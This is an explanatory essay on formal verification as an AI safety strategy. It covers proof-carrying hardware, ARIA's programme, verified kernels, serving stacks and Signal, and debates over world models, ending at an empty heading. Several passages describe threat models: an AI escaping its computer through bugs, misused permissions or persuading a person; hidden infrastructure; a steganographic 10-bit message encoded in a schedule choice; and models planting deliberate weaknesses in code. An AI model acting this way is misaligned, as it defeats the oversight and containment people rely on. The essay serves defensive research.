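A rule that AI must come with a proof would achieve little if people could ignore it, so Tegmark and Omohundro want the hardware to enforce it. They start from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it will meet some specification when run, and the computer checks the proof before running it, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program.

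They would build this check into chips. A GPU, the type of processor that runs most advanced AI, would run only programs that came with a valid proof that they met the chip's specification. Similar checks, which they call provable contracts, would control drones, factories and laboratory machines. Other contracts would set the rules for changing these contracts, such as a voting procedure.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that wants to use AI to design and release a virus. The design software would not produce a design without proof that it was safe for humans. If the group used other software, a data centre would not run it, and if the group already had a design, a DNA synthesis machine would not make it. The drones meant to spread the virus would not fly. The advantage is that the attackers would have to get past several independent barriers. But each barrier needs its own specification,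 and "safe for humans" is much harder to define than "does not crash".

The hardware must also resist physical attack, since someone could open a chip and bypass the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and then erase the cryptographic keys the device needs to work. Existing devices do versions of this, but Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack. Such a proof would require a formal model of everything an attacker could do to the device.

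Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, followed by the GPUs that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. Every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to comply, because a single holdout could supply everyone who wanted to avoid the rule. The scheme would also do nothing about chips already in use. A strict version would exclude today's leading AI models, since nobody has proved them safe. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally be conventional programs that AI has written or extracted from neural networks.

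### Less ambitious guarantees

Much of the proposal does not depend on a complete definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means having no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Level 3 consists of handwritten specifications for limited properties, and they think some of these are already feasible. Examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working after a set time or outside a set area.

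A narrow task can make the specification even easier to write. When an AI translates a program from C to Rust, the specification mostly requires the new program to behave like the old one, and the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker could do. Claude did a task of this kind when it wrote a Python interpreter along with its proof.

The guarantee can be weaker than a proof that harm never happens. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees require level 8 or above. At level 8, the developers test the system and can calculate how much of its possible behaviour they have not covered. Level 9 requires a reliable upper bound on the chance of failure, and a proof that the chance is zero within the model also counts. Modern fuzzing, which uses information about a program's internal states, is only level 5. On this scale,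 Claude took 239 test programs from about level 5 to level 9.

They also allow for a system that can detect when its guarantee no longer applies. A self-driving car might have a detailed specification for the roads and weather in its world model, and a monitor that checks whether conditions still match the model. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with a simpler specification that depends on fewer assumptions. This would help in the tank example, where the model left out rain, as long as the monitor could detect rain.

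Bengio has pursued a different kind of guarantee, about an AI that only makes predictions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes an early version of this work in the same family of approaches. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a safety argument for this design, the "Scientist AI", which is supposed to predict honestly and have no stake in the effects of its predictions. The argument depends on assumptions about the system, so it offers less than a proof about a finished AI. Bengio has also asked workers at leading AI companies, in an open letter, to consider leaving. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) links the letter to efforts to buy time for developing AI that is safe by design.

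### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million. Its programme began in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that allows only the actions it can verify are safe.

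That plan has changed. Ammann, another of the 17 authors, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the original plan had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this assumption proved wrong.

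ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI models, but moved the money into tools that any AI could use to write and check proofs. The October results suggest this was sensible, since a general-purpose model was able to write very large proofs. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is instead funding eight cybersecurity projects. The projects' goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

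Modelling even one physical system can take a lot of work. One ARIA-funded team that wants to make medicine supply chains more reliable interviewed more than 80 people in the industry as part of its work on mathematical models of them. A world model covering everything a general-purpose AI might affect would be far larger.

Ammann still wants guarantees that include upper bounds on the probability of harm, and expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. But the programme, due to end in late 2027, now aims mainly to make society more resilient to powerful AI already in use, starting with the software society depends on.

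## The case for proving the software that AI writes and runs on

ARIA's change of course brought it closer to people who want to improve AI safety by proving properties of ordinary software, rather than trying to prove that an AI is safe. This software includes the systems that store AI models, the systems that limit what AI agents can reach, and the code that AI writes. Supporters of this approach include the verification companies Theorem and Galois, the Beneficial AI Foundation, and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who surveyed formal-methods experts on AI safety in June 2026 with Sarma, Steratore and Bhatt. The approach is compatible with seeking proofs about AI itself. Tegmark, for example, wants to require proof for powerful AI and also presents the foundation's software tools.

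The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to define harm or model society. Engineers already know how to state mathematically that one customer's program cannot read another's memory. A proof of this is useful even if nobody ever proves anything about the AI.

### The bugs that patching leaves behind

Galois makes the security argument in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. With the help of Claude Mythos and other AI models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming because attackers can use such models too, and they need only one exploitable bug, while defenders have to find them all.

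Suppose a program has 500 exploitable bugs, and the defenders' AI has a 99% chance of finding each one. It will miss five on average. If the chances are independent, the probability that it misses none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Galois calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need". A proof that the program has no memory errors, for example, would rule out every bug of that kind, including the ones nobody has found.

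The argument somewhat exaggerates the defenders' problem. A good model missed the five remaining bugs, so an attacker with a similar model may miss them too, and defenders can search before they release the software. But defenders cannot tell when they have found every bug, and a newer model may find some that theirs missed. Proof is therefore most valuable against an attacker whose AI is better than the defenders', which is the situation people worried about advanced AI have in mind. "Last patch" is still too strong, because someone has to repair the proof whenever programmers change the software, and the proof does not rule out bugs outside the property it covers.

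### Protecting model weights and confining agents

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers in its neural network, can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its safeguards. The weights sit on computers that run millions of lines of ordinary software, and a single memory error in a program that handles outside requests can give an intruder a way in.

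*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists properties worth proving about such systems. For example, a proof might show that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, that access controls govern which resources a process can read or write, or that limits on sending data out always hold. The agenda ranks formal verification ninth in importance, so even people who favour it for AI security do not consider it the most urgent task.

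The most useful software to prove correct is probably the software that keeps other programs separate, because it is fairly small and a great deal depends on it. Cloud companies use a program called a hypervisor to run many customers' virtual machines, which are simulated computers, on one physical computer. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Amazon's cloud business AWS announced a formally verified layer beneath its hypervisor. The layer keeps customers' virtual machines separate from one another and from the hypervisor.

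The layer does this mainly by controlling translation tables. When a virtual machine uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in that machine's table to find the real location. If no entry in the table leads to another customer's memory, no instruction the machine runs can read that memory through the table. So the proof can focus on the small program that edits the tables, without covering the software that customers run. AWS designed the layer for verification from the start, which makes it much easier to verify than old code written without proof in mind.

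The seL4 kernel similarly separates programs on one computer. According to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, the company Proofcraft has proved that on 64-bit ARM processors the kernel prevents programs from learning information without authorisation. An earlier proof covers integrity, meaning that programs cannot change data without authorisation either. Like all seL4 proofs, these depend on a published list of assumptions.

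Separation of this kind can also protect the world from an AI. If an agent runs in one compartment and the passwords it should not have are in another, the separation protects them from both the agent and an outside attacker who has taken it over. The obvious precedent is DARPA's helicopter test, in which attackers could not break out of the Linux side of the computer. Defense One (2025) reports that expert attack teams also failed to compromise the flight software of a quadcopter from the same programme. Those failed attacks are good evidence of security, but calling the software "unbreakable", as the article does, goes beyond both the tests and the proofs, which covered only specified properties.

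### Proving the software that serves a model

Some of the software that AI runs on is new, and operating-system proofs don't cover it. One example is inference-serving software, which decides how to share GPUs among the people sending questions to a language model. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build such software with machine-checked guarantees. Keystone has collaborators at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, and ARIA funds it through its call for cybersecurity projects.

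Fast serving software uses several tricks that make it easy to introduce errors. With continuous batching, the GPU works on many people's requests together and adds a new one as soon as another finishes. Prefix caching saves the work done on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for other prompts that begin the same way. Paged attention stores the model's working data for each conversation in blocks scattered across memory and uses a table to track which conversation each block belongs to. A mistake in that table could put part of one customer's conversation into another's answer. Other mistakes could let one malicious request stop the service for everybody.

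Keystone's plan is to prove refinement, as the seL4 team did. The specification is a simple function that defines what the model should compute, with no batching, caching or paging. The proof must show that the complicated, fast program can only produce results that the simple function allows. This is a good target for proof because the specification is short and everyone agrees that the optimizations should not change the answer. But Keystone has only recently begun, so for now it is evidence only that researchers consider such a proof feasible.

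The programs that run on the GPU sit below the serving software. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the start-up SF-Tensor is writing a formal description in Lean of PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's GPUs, so that people can prove GPU programs correct. Irving has looked further ahead, to compilers, the Linux kernel and chips, but adds a caveat about letting AI write the specifications.

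The existing proofs about the Linux kernel are still small. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* presents one about Binder, a driver that programs use to communicate with each other. It shows that the part of the driver that decodes the bytes a program sends returns either a valid object or an error code for any input, and never panics (Rust's term for halting on an error). The proof relies on one unproved assumption about the sizes of data types. The theorem is useful because this code receives hostile input, but it covers only a fragment of one driver.

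*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports an attempt to verify every layer at once. In five weeks, one person with consumer AI subscriptions built a system that runs from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, with each layer verified to a stated grade. The paper's author, a specialist in formal methods, does not claim that others could do the same. The grades matter because a stack with weaker guarantees at some layers does not have a complete proof from top to bottom.

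### How people could accept code they have not read

AI can write code faster than people can review it. If review delays releases, companies will be tempted to deploy code that nobody has read, including code a model wrote for the systems meant to control it. Such code might contain a mistake or, if the model is untrustworthy, a deliberate weakness. A proof that the code meets its specification would rule out any mistake or weakness that violates the specification.

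An example from de Moura, the creator of Lean, shows what people would read instead of the code. A general-purpose AI converted zlib, the compression library, from C to Lean. The new version passed the library's test suite, and the AI then proved a theorem about it. Without the Lean notation, the theorem is:

> For every piece of data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, and every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original data.

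A programmer can understand this statement in a minute without knowing how compression works. Once people had agreed on it, the model would have to submit its code with a proof and revise them until the checker accepted the proof. People could then trust that the code has this property without reading it.

A "compressor" that left its input unchanged, paired with a "decompressor" that did the same, would satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. The test suite rules this out here. But in general, people who read only the specification have to notice what it doesn't require, which is why Irving's caveat matters. If a model writes both the specification and the code, a careful human reading of the specification is the only protection left.

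The checker must also reject some logically valid proofs, because a model could prove an easier theorem than the agreed one or add an assumption that makes the agreed theorem trivial. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a grader that tests for both, and for invalid steps. Tegmark presents VeriLib, a tool from the Beneficial AI Foundation that lists every unproved step and added assumption, with a reason for each, so that readers don't have to rely on the word "verified" alone.

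### lf-lean: one specification for 1,276 translations

If an AI writes a thousand programs, people have a thousand specifications to read, which could become a bottleneck. Theorem's answer is a "task-level specification generator", a program that automatically produces the specification for every task of a certain type, so that people review the generator once instead of every specification.

This works best when new code should behave exactly like old code. Translating a program into another language is such a task, and so is making it faster. Theorem built a generator called rocq-dove for translations from Rocq to Lean, and tried it on *Logical Foundations*, a textbook about programming and proof with 1,276 formal statements. These include definitions and programs as well as theorems. For each one, the process has five steps:

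1. The generator reads the Rocq original and produces a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. The AI writes the translation in Lean.
3. Another program converts the Lean version back into Rocq, because the theorem has to compare two things in the same language.
4. The AI proves in Rocq that the original and the returned version are equivalent.
5. The grader accepts the translation and proof together, or sends the AI back to try again.

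Defining "equivalent" was harder than it sounds. Two data types count as equivalent if there are functions to convert values from each to the other and back without losing anything. For a function f on numbers, a translation f′ must then give the converted answer for every converted input, so that

> to(f(n)) = f′(to(n)), for every n.

However, this kind of definition is far too loose when applied naively to theorems. It would make any two true statements equivalent, since a proof of one can always stand in for a proof of the other. An AI could then translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "true" and pass. Theorem closed this loophole by requiring the parts of a statement to match as well as the whole. Much can depend on a definition that people read only once, because a mistake in the generator would affect all 1,276 results.

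Without help, the AI models produced verified translations of 1,237 statements, or 97%. The other 39 included six very difficult ones that blocked the rest. People solved those six by hand in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the remaining 33.

Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and a single statement can have up to 61 dependencies. When Theorem had a model translate a statement together with everything it depended on, the model never succeeded with more than nine dependencies. Theorem then supplied the dependencies already translated and verified, so the model handled only one new piece at a time. This is encouraging for larger software, since programmers already divide it into parts. It also means the 97% partly reflects how easily the textbook can be divided.

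Theorem estimates that people would have needed about 2.75 years to do the same job, 350 times as long as the 15 hours it took. Only the 15 hours were measured, and they don't include building rocq-dove. The difference would still be large if the estimate were several times too high. A more serious limitation is that the textbook's programs are small and written in a language made for proof. Even so, the 6,000 lines of Rocq required about 215,000 lines of equivalence proofs.

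AI has also proved equivalence for more ordinary code. Fonseca reports that Aristotle, an AI agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

Theorem argues that much of the work of adding features also involves transforming existing behaviour, so the same approach could extend to new software. This is less convincing, because the old program does not define the new part of a feature. A perfect translation also keeps any faults in the original program.

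### Cryptographic code and the division of labour

Cryptography is a good place to try proofs on real software, because the code is fairly short, mistakes can do serious harm, and mathematicians have often defined what the code should compute. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes verified Rust code that Microsoft has released for two standard algorithms, SHA-3 and ML-KEM. AI agents write some of the proofs, and anyone can check them independently.

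Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, give an unusually clear account of what the AI did and what people still had to do. They first used existing tools to translate Rust code into Lean, then wrote a specification by hand or took one from a library of formal cryptography. People and AI systems wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them all.

One of their examples is a function in Plonky3, a toolkit for systems that let one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. In each round, the procedure folds a large table of data into a smaller one, and the function sets how far to fold. It returns the smallest of three numbers: the distance to the final size, the distance to the size at which the next input arrives, and a fixed maximum. If these are 15, 2 and 4, it returns 2.

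In February 2026 an AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about this function. The first is that the result never exceeds the maximum, and the second is that it never exceeds the distance to the final size, provided that the current size is larger than the final one. Without that condition, the program would be subtracting a larger number from a smaller one in a format that has no negative numbers. As published, the second theorem also covers only calls in which no further input is due. Both theorems set useful safety limits, but a function that always returned zero, and so never folded anything, would also satisfy them.

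Klaus and colleagues acknowledge that two theorems are a small sample. In their experience, AI handled routine case-splitting and simple arithmetic well, while people still designed the specifications, chose the mathematical definitions and found the loop invariants. Lean (2026) describes a similar division of work in a larger project. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, proved the soundness of the borrow checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. The proof took 27 working days instead of an estimated five or six months, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

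This division has since shifted. By October, Claude was proving theorems about whole binaries, including their loops. People still cannot safely hand over the specifications, although they can get help writing them.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

The most impressive examples so far are Google DeepMind's proofs about libsignal, the library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri and colleagues call these proofs the first to connect the security guarantees of a widely used cryptographic protocol to an unmodified implementation. This matters because a secure design doesn't protect users if the code implements it incorrectly, for instance by using a key twice.

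Besides forward secrecy, the proofs cover the handshake in which two people's devices agree on a secret key, and authentication, which confirms to each person who the other is. They also cover post-compromise security, which means that if an attacker steals a conversation's keys, the conversation can become private again once the devices exchange new ones. These properties are much richer than a guarantee that the software never crashes.

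AlphaProof Code, the system behind the proofs, divides the work roughly as supporters of this approach recommend. A human-guided agent writes the specifications, and people approve them. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms that it establishes the approved specification. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the DeepMind announcement, reports over three million lines of proof, while the technical paper gives about 6.5 million.

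Those 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the ARM processor. The proof is about 250 times as long as the part that needs human judgement. But those 26,000 lines are about three times the length of the seL4 kernel's C code, so even reading only the specification can be a lot of difficult work.

According to the DeepMind post quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), human experts reviewed every specification. Agents then audited the proof and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again. The audit saves time, but it reintroduces the need for some trust in AI, since an unreliable agent could fail to mark the code that most needs attention. The experts' review of all the specifications makes this much less of a worry.

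The project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it covered. When the researchers ran the system on older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not meet the specification. This is good evidence that the specifications rule out real flaws, at least those made in the past.

As with the 123 libraries, the theorem covers less than the headlines suggest. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a test program built around libsignal's code for one-to-one conversations. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* notes that they exclude group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and side channels (leaks through, for example, the time a computation takes). Someone who takes over a phone can read the messages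 on its screen without breaking any of the proved properties.

A separate public project, Signal Shot, also aims to verify Signal in Lean. It would translate the Rust source code with Aeneas, one of the tools that Klaus and colleagues used. A proof about source code is easier for Signal's programmers to follow and maintain, but it assumes that the compiler is correct, an assumption DeepMind's approach avoids. In his plan for the project, de Moura writes that the barrier is now the tools around AI rather than AI capability. DeepMind's proofs support his view that capability is no longer the barrier.

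### Good software and bad aims

None of this makes a model's aims good, and supporters don't claim that it does. *AI Security Priorities* says that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks but can secure substantial portions of the vulnerable components. If a model gives dangerous advice, Keystone's software would still deliver it unaltered to the right customer. An agent with permission to send emails can send a fraudulent one even if the mail server is fully verified.

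Secure software can limit the damage. An AI that wanted to leave the computer it runs on could exploit a bug, misuse a permission it already has, or persuade a person to help. Proof can prevent the first, at least for bugs that the specification covers, but not the other two. That protection is still worth having, particularly if AI becomes better than people at finding bugs.

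## The case that proof leaves the main dangers untouched

Sceptics think that most of the danger from advanced AI comes from what AI systems might do to people, living things and societies, and that proof cannot cover this. They build on two objections to program verification that are decades older than the debate about AI safety.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that people come to trust a mathematical proof by working with it. Its author explains it to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. This process tends to expose errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem, for example, was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

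Nobody does this with a proof that a program is correct, because such proofs are very long and dull. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people could only take them on faith or ignore them. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They wrote that this message would never appear for a real program.

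They were wrong about that. The seL4 team verified a working kernel 30 years later, and Claude's proof about cJSON is about 24 times as long, per line of code, as the proof they imagined. Their main argument has also weakened, because a sound checker verifies every step of a proof, which human referees do badly. It would have rejected Kempe's flawed proof of the four-color theorem. People still need to examine the checker and the definitions, but they can do that once for thousands of proofs.

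Some mathematicians want a proof they can read. Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, describes being criticised for not reading a Lean proof that ChatGPT generated, and not intending to, and titles the reply "Why I don't trust Lean code from AI". In mathematics, a proof that nobody understands loses much of its value even if it is correct. This matters less for software, since users of a decompressor want it not to crash and don't need to understand why it doesn't.

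The 1979 paper remains controversial. Omohundro says it set computer science back by decades, though the 20 person-years that seL4's proof took seem enough to explain why few people verified software. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Leslie Lamport credits the paper with excellent observations, but he thinks it presents a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic view that only the most naive supporters of verification held. The title of Lipton's *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) comes from a similar complaint, which he received when an editor included the paper in a collection of 46 classics.

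Two of De Millo and colleagues' other arguments have held up better. One is that no proof can show that a formal specification matches the informal idea people started with of what the program should do. The other is that a proof is worth much less if people adjust the program and the specification to fit each other. The October theorems are fairly safe from this second objection because programmers had written the fuzz tests before anyone thought of proving them, though they are less safe where Claude changed the code until the theorem held.

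The other argument is that designers who believe a program cannot fail remove the safeguards, so when a failure does come, it is much worse. De Millo and colleagues call this the Titanic effect. Their example is Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, whose designers left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. A company would be making the same mistake if it relaxed its monitoring of an AI agent because the software confining the agent had been proved secure.

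### A theorem about an abstract program

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification was impossible in principle, because no proof can guarantee what a program will do when someone runs it. He reasoned that a proof can give certainty about abstract things such as algorithms, but a running program is part of a physical computer, and people can know how a physical thing will behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.

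The article caused an uproar among computer scientists. The logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 review of the dispute, agrees with Fetzer that the theorems are about a mathematical model of the computer, but points out that all applied mathematics works this way. Engineers calculate the load on a model of a bridge, and their results are only as good as the model's match to the real bridge. The match is unusually good for computers, because people designed them to behave like the model.

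Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks the argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary, which the seL4 team does not claim. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the team still tests the code the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and how the kernel works with other software. The team also tests verified code to check that the kernel's interface is what people intended. De Millo and colleagues said no proof could cover this informal step.

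Fetzer's objection is therefore weak against a theorem about a kernel, but stronger against one about a system that includes people. As Barwise wrote in 1989, showing that a whole computer system does its job would require modeling its surroundings and its users, including their beliefs, desires and physical abilities. He considered this far harder than modeling the computer or the solar system.

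### No model of a body, a mind or a society

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes this its main objection to guaranteed safe AI, the proposal to require a proof of safety relative to a world model. Its first example is the lander that put NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

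The harms people fear most from AI are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a whole body for a year would take nearly a billion billion times as much work, even if human cells were equally simple.

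The simulation would also need the body's starting state. A team at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 billion terabytes.

Misinformation may be harder still. A chatbot's developers cannot know whether someone will read its answer alone, post it online or put it in a political speech, so they don't know whose minds to model. They would also struggle to define misinformation, since a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

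Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers that a world model can be useful without being exact. It has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it can be imprecise, like the range for the factory's demand in the tank example. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't.

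Ammann applies this to the virus. To infect someone, a virus has to get into a cell. So one could pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres instead of a whole body. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect people. The test would also reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies.

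This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation would be enough, though Ammann admits that it is beyond current capabilities in various ways. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone inserts a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

Omohundro gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make any others. The theorem would then involve no biology, but the machine would be only as safe as the board's list, which nobody has proved anything about. The proof would also establish much less than the one required in his 2023 paper with Tegmark, where design software had to prove that its product was safe for humans.

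### Harm somewhere else

These difficulties remain even when everything involved is software, argues a self-described supporter of proof-carrying code in the discussion of Dickson's essay on the forum LessWrong. The commenter considers it feasible to prove that a program has no buffer overflows, or never runs two motors in opposite directions. But suppose that an old database server somewhere on the internet has an unknown bug, and that a series of ordinary, innocent-looking requests triggers it. It is hard to see how anyone could specify that a program never sends that series, because the specification would have to describe every way in which the program's actions might harm any other system.

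Omohundro proposes proving things about the system that might be attacked instead. If a database server is proved to withstand any series of requests, nobody needs to prove that other programs won't try to break it. The October theorems work this way, since they cover every input under 64 MiB, including any that a hostile AI might choose. This is the best reply available, but it protects only the systems that people have verified. Another commenter points out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight. Omohundro concedes that this problem is "potentially huge", and that the period before everything runs on proved infrastructure would be the most dangerous.

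Nobody can prove that people are secure against manipulation, as Omohundro wants to prove that servers are secure against attack. A sufficiently capable AI might manipulate whoever reads its answers, and Ammann lists this among the dangers that guaranteed safe AI should address. One critic asked in response how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that covers every way a person might react.

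Ammann's proposal avoids the need for one by limiting how much the AI can communicate. Suppose someone asks an AI for a delivery schedule, and 1,024 schedules meet the specification. The AI can send a hidden 10-bit message through its choice of schedule, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where this is too strict, developers could instead limit the number of bits.

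This needs no model of the reader's mind, but most of what people ask AI for, such as advice, explanations and designs, has no single correct answer. Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended. The approach is better suited to electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and turned down an offer of co-authorship. He says, with frustration, that supporters talk about narrow, well-understood tasks when asked whether the plan is feasible, but about powerful general AI when explaining why it is needed. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the biological proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

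The criticism fairly describes the debate. It would matter less if many narrow systems could together do most of the useful work of a general one, as Ammann hopes. But so far companies have mostly built general-purpose models and sold them to the public.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. Young shows that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so computer scientists expect the hardest cases to take impractically long. Such results are less discouraging than they sound because, as Omohundro says of a similar objection, developers don't have to verify every possible system and can design theirs to be easy to verify.

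### When the model may be wrong

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the world model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most ε if the model is right, and let δ be the chance that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the proof says nothing, and the chance of harm could be anything up to 1. Therefore

> P(harm) ≤ ε × (1 − δ) + 1 × δ ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the total is 1.0001%. Making the proof a thousand times stronger, so that ε is one in a billion, reduces the total only to 1.0000001%, while making the model ten times more reliable reduces it to about 0.1%. So once ε is well below δ, better proofs barely reduce the total, and further progress has to come from making the model more reliable.

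The sum is an upper limit, and the real risk may be much lower, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. A bridge can stand for a century even if the engineer's model of the wind was slightly off. But a powerful AI looking for ways around its restrictions would search for the places where the model is wrong, so the chance that an error leads to harm could be close to 1.

Ammann's main precaution is a monitor with a backup system, like the self-driving car's in the earlier example. If the monitor catches 99% of the dangerous errors in time, and the backup is safe, the limit falls from about 1% to about 0.01%, a far larger improvement than any proof could make at that point. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. By these figures, it would still help. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that "guarantee" is a misleading word once the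 limit depends on a monitor, since the 99% comes from experience and not from proof.

### Are narrow tasks different?

The value of a proof therefore depends on whether δ is small. It probably is for some narrow tasks, such as modelling a processor, and a short time horizon also helps. Ammann describes a design that pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The proof only has to show that the system will stay, over the next two steps, in a state from which the cautious controller can recover, not that the advanced controller is always safe. If the system might leave those states, the cautious controller takes over.

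In the earlier example of the chemical tank, the model left out rain, which could add a great deal of water over a month. Over two minutes rain adds very little, so a small safety margin would cover the omission, as long as the system keeps measuring the level and the cautious controller can open a drain. This works for harms that build up slowly and can be reversed, but it would not help with a single message that gives someone the design of a weapon.

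Even for narrow tasks, developers would need evidence from testing that δ is small. To be 95% confident that a method of building world models goes dangerously wrong less than 1% of the time, they would have to use about 300 models built with it without finding a dangerous error. In practice, people will have to trust a world model for the reasons De Millo and colleagues gave for trusting a theorem: many people have examined it and used it without finding anything wrong.

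### What "formally verified" should mean

Keles shares some of these doubts but is very optimistic about formal verification and glad that AI has made it cheaper. He objects to the phrase "formally verified software" and wants people to say "formally verifying X properties of Y" instead.

Keles argues that the phrase "formally verified" used to do little harm because verification was so difficult. When researchers spent years on a kernel or a compiler, their reputations depended on proving something worthwhile, and other experts reviewed the work and built on it. AI has removed that protection. Keles guesses that it has multiplied the amount of software in the world by 10 and the amount of such software described as formally verified by perhaps 1,000. Reviewers cannot keep up, and software can get the label even when the theorem proved about it is trivial.

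Keles's argument is a more defensible form of the one De Millo and colleagues made in 1979. They worried that nobody would read the proofs, but a checker can do that. Keles is worried about unread definitions, which a checker can't judge. He contrasts a proof with a bug report, which is about one input that anyone can try. Because a proof is about all inputs, a mistake in any of its definitions can undermine the whole claim.

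Better wording would make weak theorems easier to recognise, though no stronger. It would also reduce the Titanic effect, since a company is less likely to remove its safeguards if a proof is labelled with exactly what it covers. Keles notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both stated the limits of their proofs when they announced them.

He also thinks that some software has no general notion of correctness to prove. He compares a database to a car's engine, whose function engineers can specify precisely, and a user interface to its seat, whose quality depends on taste and comfort. De Millo and colleagues made a similar point, citing an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up more than half the code in real systems.

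### How sceptics read the October proofs

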